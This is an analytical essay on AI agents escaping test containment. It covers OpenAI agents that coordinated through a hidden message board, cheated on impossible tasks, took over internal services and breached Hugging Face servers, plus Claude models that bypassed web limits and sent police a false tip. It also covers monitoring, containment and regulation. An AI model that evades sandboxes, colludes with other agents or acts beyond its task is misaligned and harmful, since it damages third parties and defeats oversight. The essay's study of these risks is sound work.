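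METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The test helped cause the trouble because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. At least some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. They were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, so even this mildest kind of elicitation added some risk.

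OpenAI said at first that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The models had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer OpenAI used never made that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and a few of them withdrew for that reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO".

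Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with public models or software packages. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

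### The warnings OpenAI missed

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later because agents were breaking into its own research systems. On 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings, which its technical report sets out.

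| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages and getting online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | An alarm led staff to agents probing the internal network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, closed the known holes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
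| 19 July | An alarm showed unusual use of internal credentials | Staff stopped the ExploitGym tests |

The agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

METR's assessment covers little of this. It examined the agents' behaviour but not the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies, so the public account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. METR also had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes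 as often unreliable.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped using the research model and locked away its weights. It is rebuilding its test environments so that one failure doesn't open a path to the internet. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

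OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so it may do less well on the next one.

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that developers would have to report only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill would therefore probably not require a developer to report a repeat of the July attack.

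### Anthropic's incidents and the end of live internet access

Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It later scanned about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

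Britain's AISI intentionally gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking test, which was its normal practice for such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since ended the practice.

On 9 October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the cases into four categories: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each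 agency and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. This small, old model could mislead the police because it had a live connection to a real website, not because anyone had drawn out a dangerous skill.

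Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It had already built a filter that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The suspension will make some tests less realistic, because a criminal who asks a model for help with biology can also let it search the web. Saved copies of some web pages only partly replace live access.

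### The comparison with pathogen research

People who want developers to get approval before elicitation compare it to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties in order to study it. In both cases, researchers create the hazard they want to guard against, and outsiders bear much of the risk. Defenders of elicitation reply that it is the only reliable way to measure what a model can do, and that a developer who skips it will learn about the model's dangerous capabilities from its customers.

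The United States has just rewritten its rules on pathogens, so the comparison can be tested against current policy. In July, the White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and restricts some research abroad.

The previous rules for high-risk life science research relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. Under the new rules, review depends on the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). AI law still resembles the old approach because it covers models above a computing threshold, regardless of what a researcher does with them.

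If review were triggered by potential consequences, the four kinds of elicitation would be treated differently. Better prompts and the removal of refusals mostly reveal skills a model already has, much as a laboratory can measure how an existing virus spreads without enhancing it. Further training toward a harmful skill is much closer to gain-of-function research. A model with bad traits would need review if it were also capable enough to do serious damage.

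The policy also spreads the decision among several parties. According to a summary from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, everyone involved in a project must review it and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories before funding or work may proceed. An independent body will evaluate potentially dangerous research. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes further independent assessments for projects that might increase harm. An AI developer, by contrast, usually makes this decision alone.

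But the policy would be a poor model for a licence. The government refuses to fund the most dangerous category of work, so no official can approve it. The duties fall on researchers and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, as the law firm Butler Snow notes. AI developers mostly pay for their own tests, so a direct copy would hardly affect them. The policy also leaves the question open for biological tests of AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology, but that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous projects.

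### Copying, containment and benefit

The likeness is weakest in how each spreads and how it can be stopped. An escaped virus can spread from person to person without anyone's help. A model's weights are easy to copy, but a copy does nothing until someone runs it on suitable hardware. In July the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the tests. That would not have stopped copies running elsewhere if someone had stolen the weights.

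Containing an AI agent is harder than containing a virus in one way and easier in another. Unlike a virus, an agent may search for a way out, so a developer can't assume that a barrier which worked last year will work on a better model. But a developer can record every command an agent gives and often read its reasoning, which a biologist can't do with a virus.

Gain-of-function research and elicitation also differ in their benefits. Gain-of-function research may produce a pathogen that would never have arisen in nature, so the value of studying it is hard to establish. Even so, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) quotes experts who warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Elicitation usually has a more direct benefit, because the model already exists and the company may be about to sell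 it. This argument is weaker for the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it, though its test scores could still have helped OpenAI decide how to secure it.

On balance, the comparison supports review before a developer trains a model in harmful skills. It gives much less support to requiring permission each time the developer wants to try a better prompt.

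### Separating the test from its containment

Much of the dispute eases when the question is how a developer should contain a test rather than whether to run it. To measure hacking ability, OpenAI had to remove the filters that would have blocked hacking attempts. It could still have monitored the models, because monitoring without intervening doesn't lower the score. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal coding, but not the ExploitGym tests, where the models had the fewest safeguards.

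OpenAI later found that other protections, the instructions and software it uses in its products, can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. An examiner would want to know whether they also lower scores on the hacking the test is meant to measure. If they don't, a developer has little reason to leave them out of the test.

The number of agents also matters. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out and a developer launches 20,000 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. This assumes the agents work independently. In July they shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. A developer therefore has to design containment for the whole test, and should remove impossible tasks or reward agents for stopping when they meet one. OpenAI has begun to train its models to stop in such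 cases.

Sealing the test and monitoring it closely make the results more accurate and reduce the risk of accidents. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a flaw by itself, and an agent that finds the answer online has not shown that it can.

### Applying the four standards

No authority has ruled on elicitation. The table applies the four standards to a large developer testing a substantially more capable model. It covers three cases, in which the developer omits full elicitation, tests with strong containment, or tests with weak containment.

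| Standard | No full elicitation | Strong containment | Weak containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | MRA if the framework promised it, otherwise no finding | No finding | MRA if the developer broke its own containment rules, otherwise no finding |
| Common practice | Observation, or an MRA if the examiner can link the omission to a foreseeable catastrophe | No finding | Observation, or an MRA if the examiner can link the weakness to a foreseeable catastrophe |
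| Added risk | No finding, or an observation that the test was too weak | No finding | MRA if evidence shows that an escape could reasonably be expected to lead to a catastrophe, otherwise an observation |
| Proof of safety | Observation, or an MRA if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer | No finding if the developer shows that containment will hold, otherwise an observation | Observation, or an MRA if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer |

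OpenAI's hardest decision to defend is resuming hacking tests on 7 July, two days after staff had found that agents controlled an internal service. Under the *Hooper* argument, an examiner could call this imprudent because OpenAI didn't monitor the agents' reasoning, a precaution it already had and used elsewhere. OpenAI could reply that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about and that no one had seen a group of agents behave this way, which would have been a good answer in May but was a weak one by July.

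To issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), the examiner would also have to link the decision to a catastrophe. Nothing published so far suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. But many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, and agents with that much access might have tampered with files that those companies use. That path to catastrophe is realistic enough to support an MRA, though an examiner who wanted stronger evidence could reasonably issue only an observation. The evidence does not show that a catastrophe was likely, so a finding of unsafe practice would go too far. Under the MRA, OpenAI could continue testing but would need better containment and a clear rule on who must stop a test.

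Common practice has since become stricter. By October, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all restricted internet access in such tests. A developer that still gave live internet access to a model without refusals would need a reason that satisfies *Bolitho*, such as that testers cannot measure a capability any other way.

### Cases that containment does not settle

Training a closed model in a harmful skill remains hard to judge. Outsiders would usually have to steal the weights before they could train the model the same way, and the developer's own training creates the version a thief would want. But the developer may need the result to decide how well to guard the weights. A supervisor could require the developer to record in advance what decision the result might change, who will have access to the trained version and when that version will be deleted. If no result would change any decision,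 the developer should not train the model in that skill.

A model can also become better at finding flaws than the people who built its test environment. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before July, and the agents still found unknown weaknesses. A developer can try weaker versions first and strengthen the barriers at each step, but it can't measure the strongest model without running it. To learn what that model can do, an examiner has to accept some risk of escape, because one who requires proof that containment will hold might never allow the test.

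Publishing the results carries a separate risk, which even perfect containment doesn't remove. OpenAI's technical report describes the July attack in detail, which helps other companies defend themselves but might also help attackers. Before publishing, OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maker and helped it check the repairs. In October Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the affected organisations to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both choices are defensible for software, because its makers can repair it.

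A method for training a model to give expert help with a biological weapon would be different, because no software update would make it safe to publish. The developer should give the supervisor the full method and publish little more than the conclusion. Outside scientists could not then check the work, so the supervisor would need its own experts to repeat the test. The supervisor would also have to guard the resulting model as carefully as the developer does.
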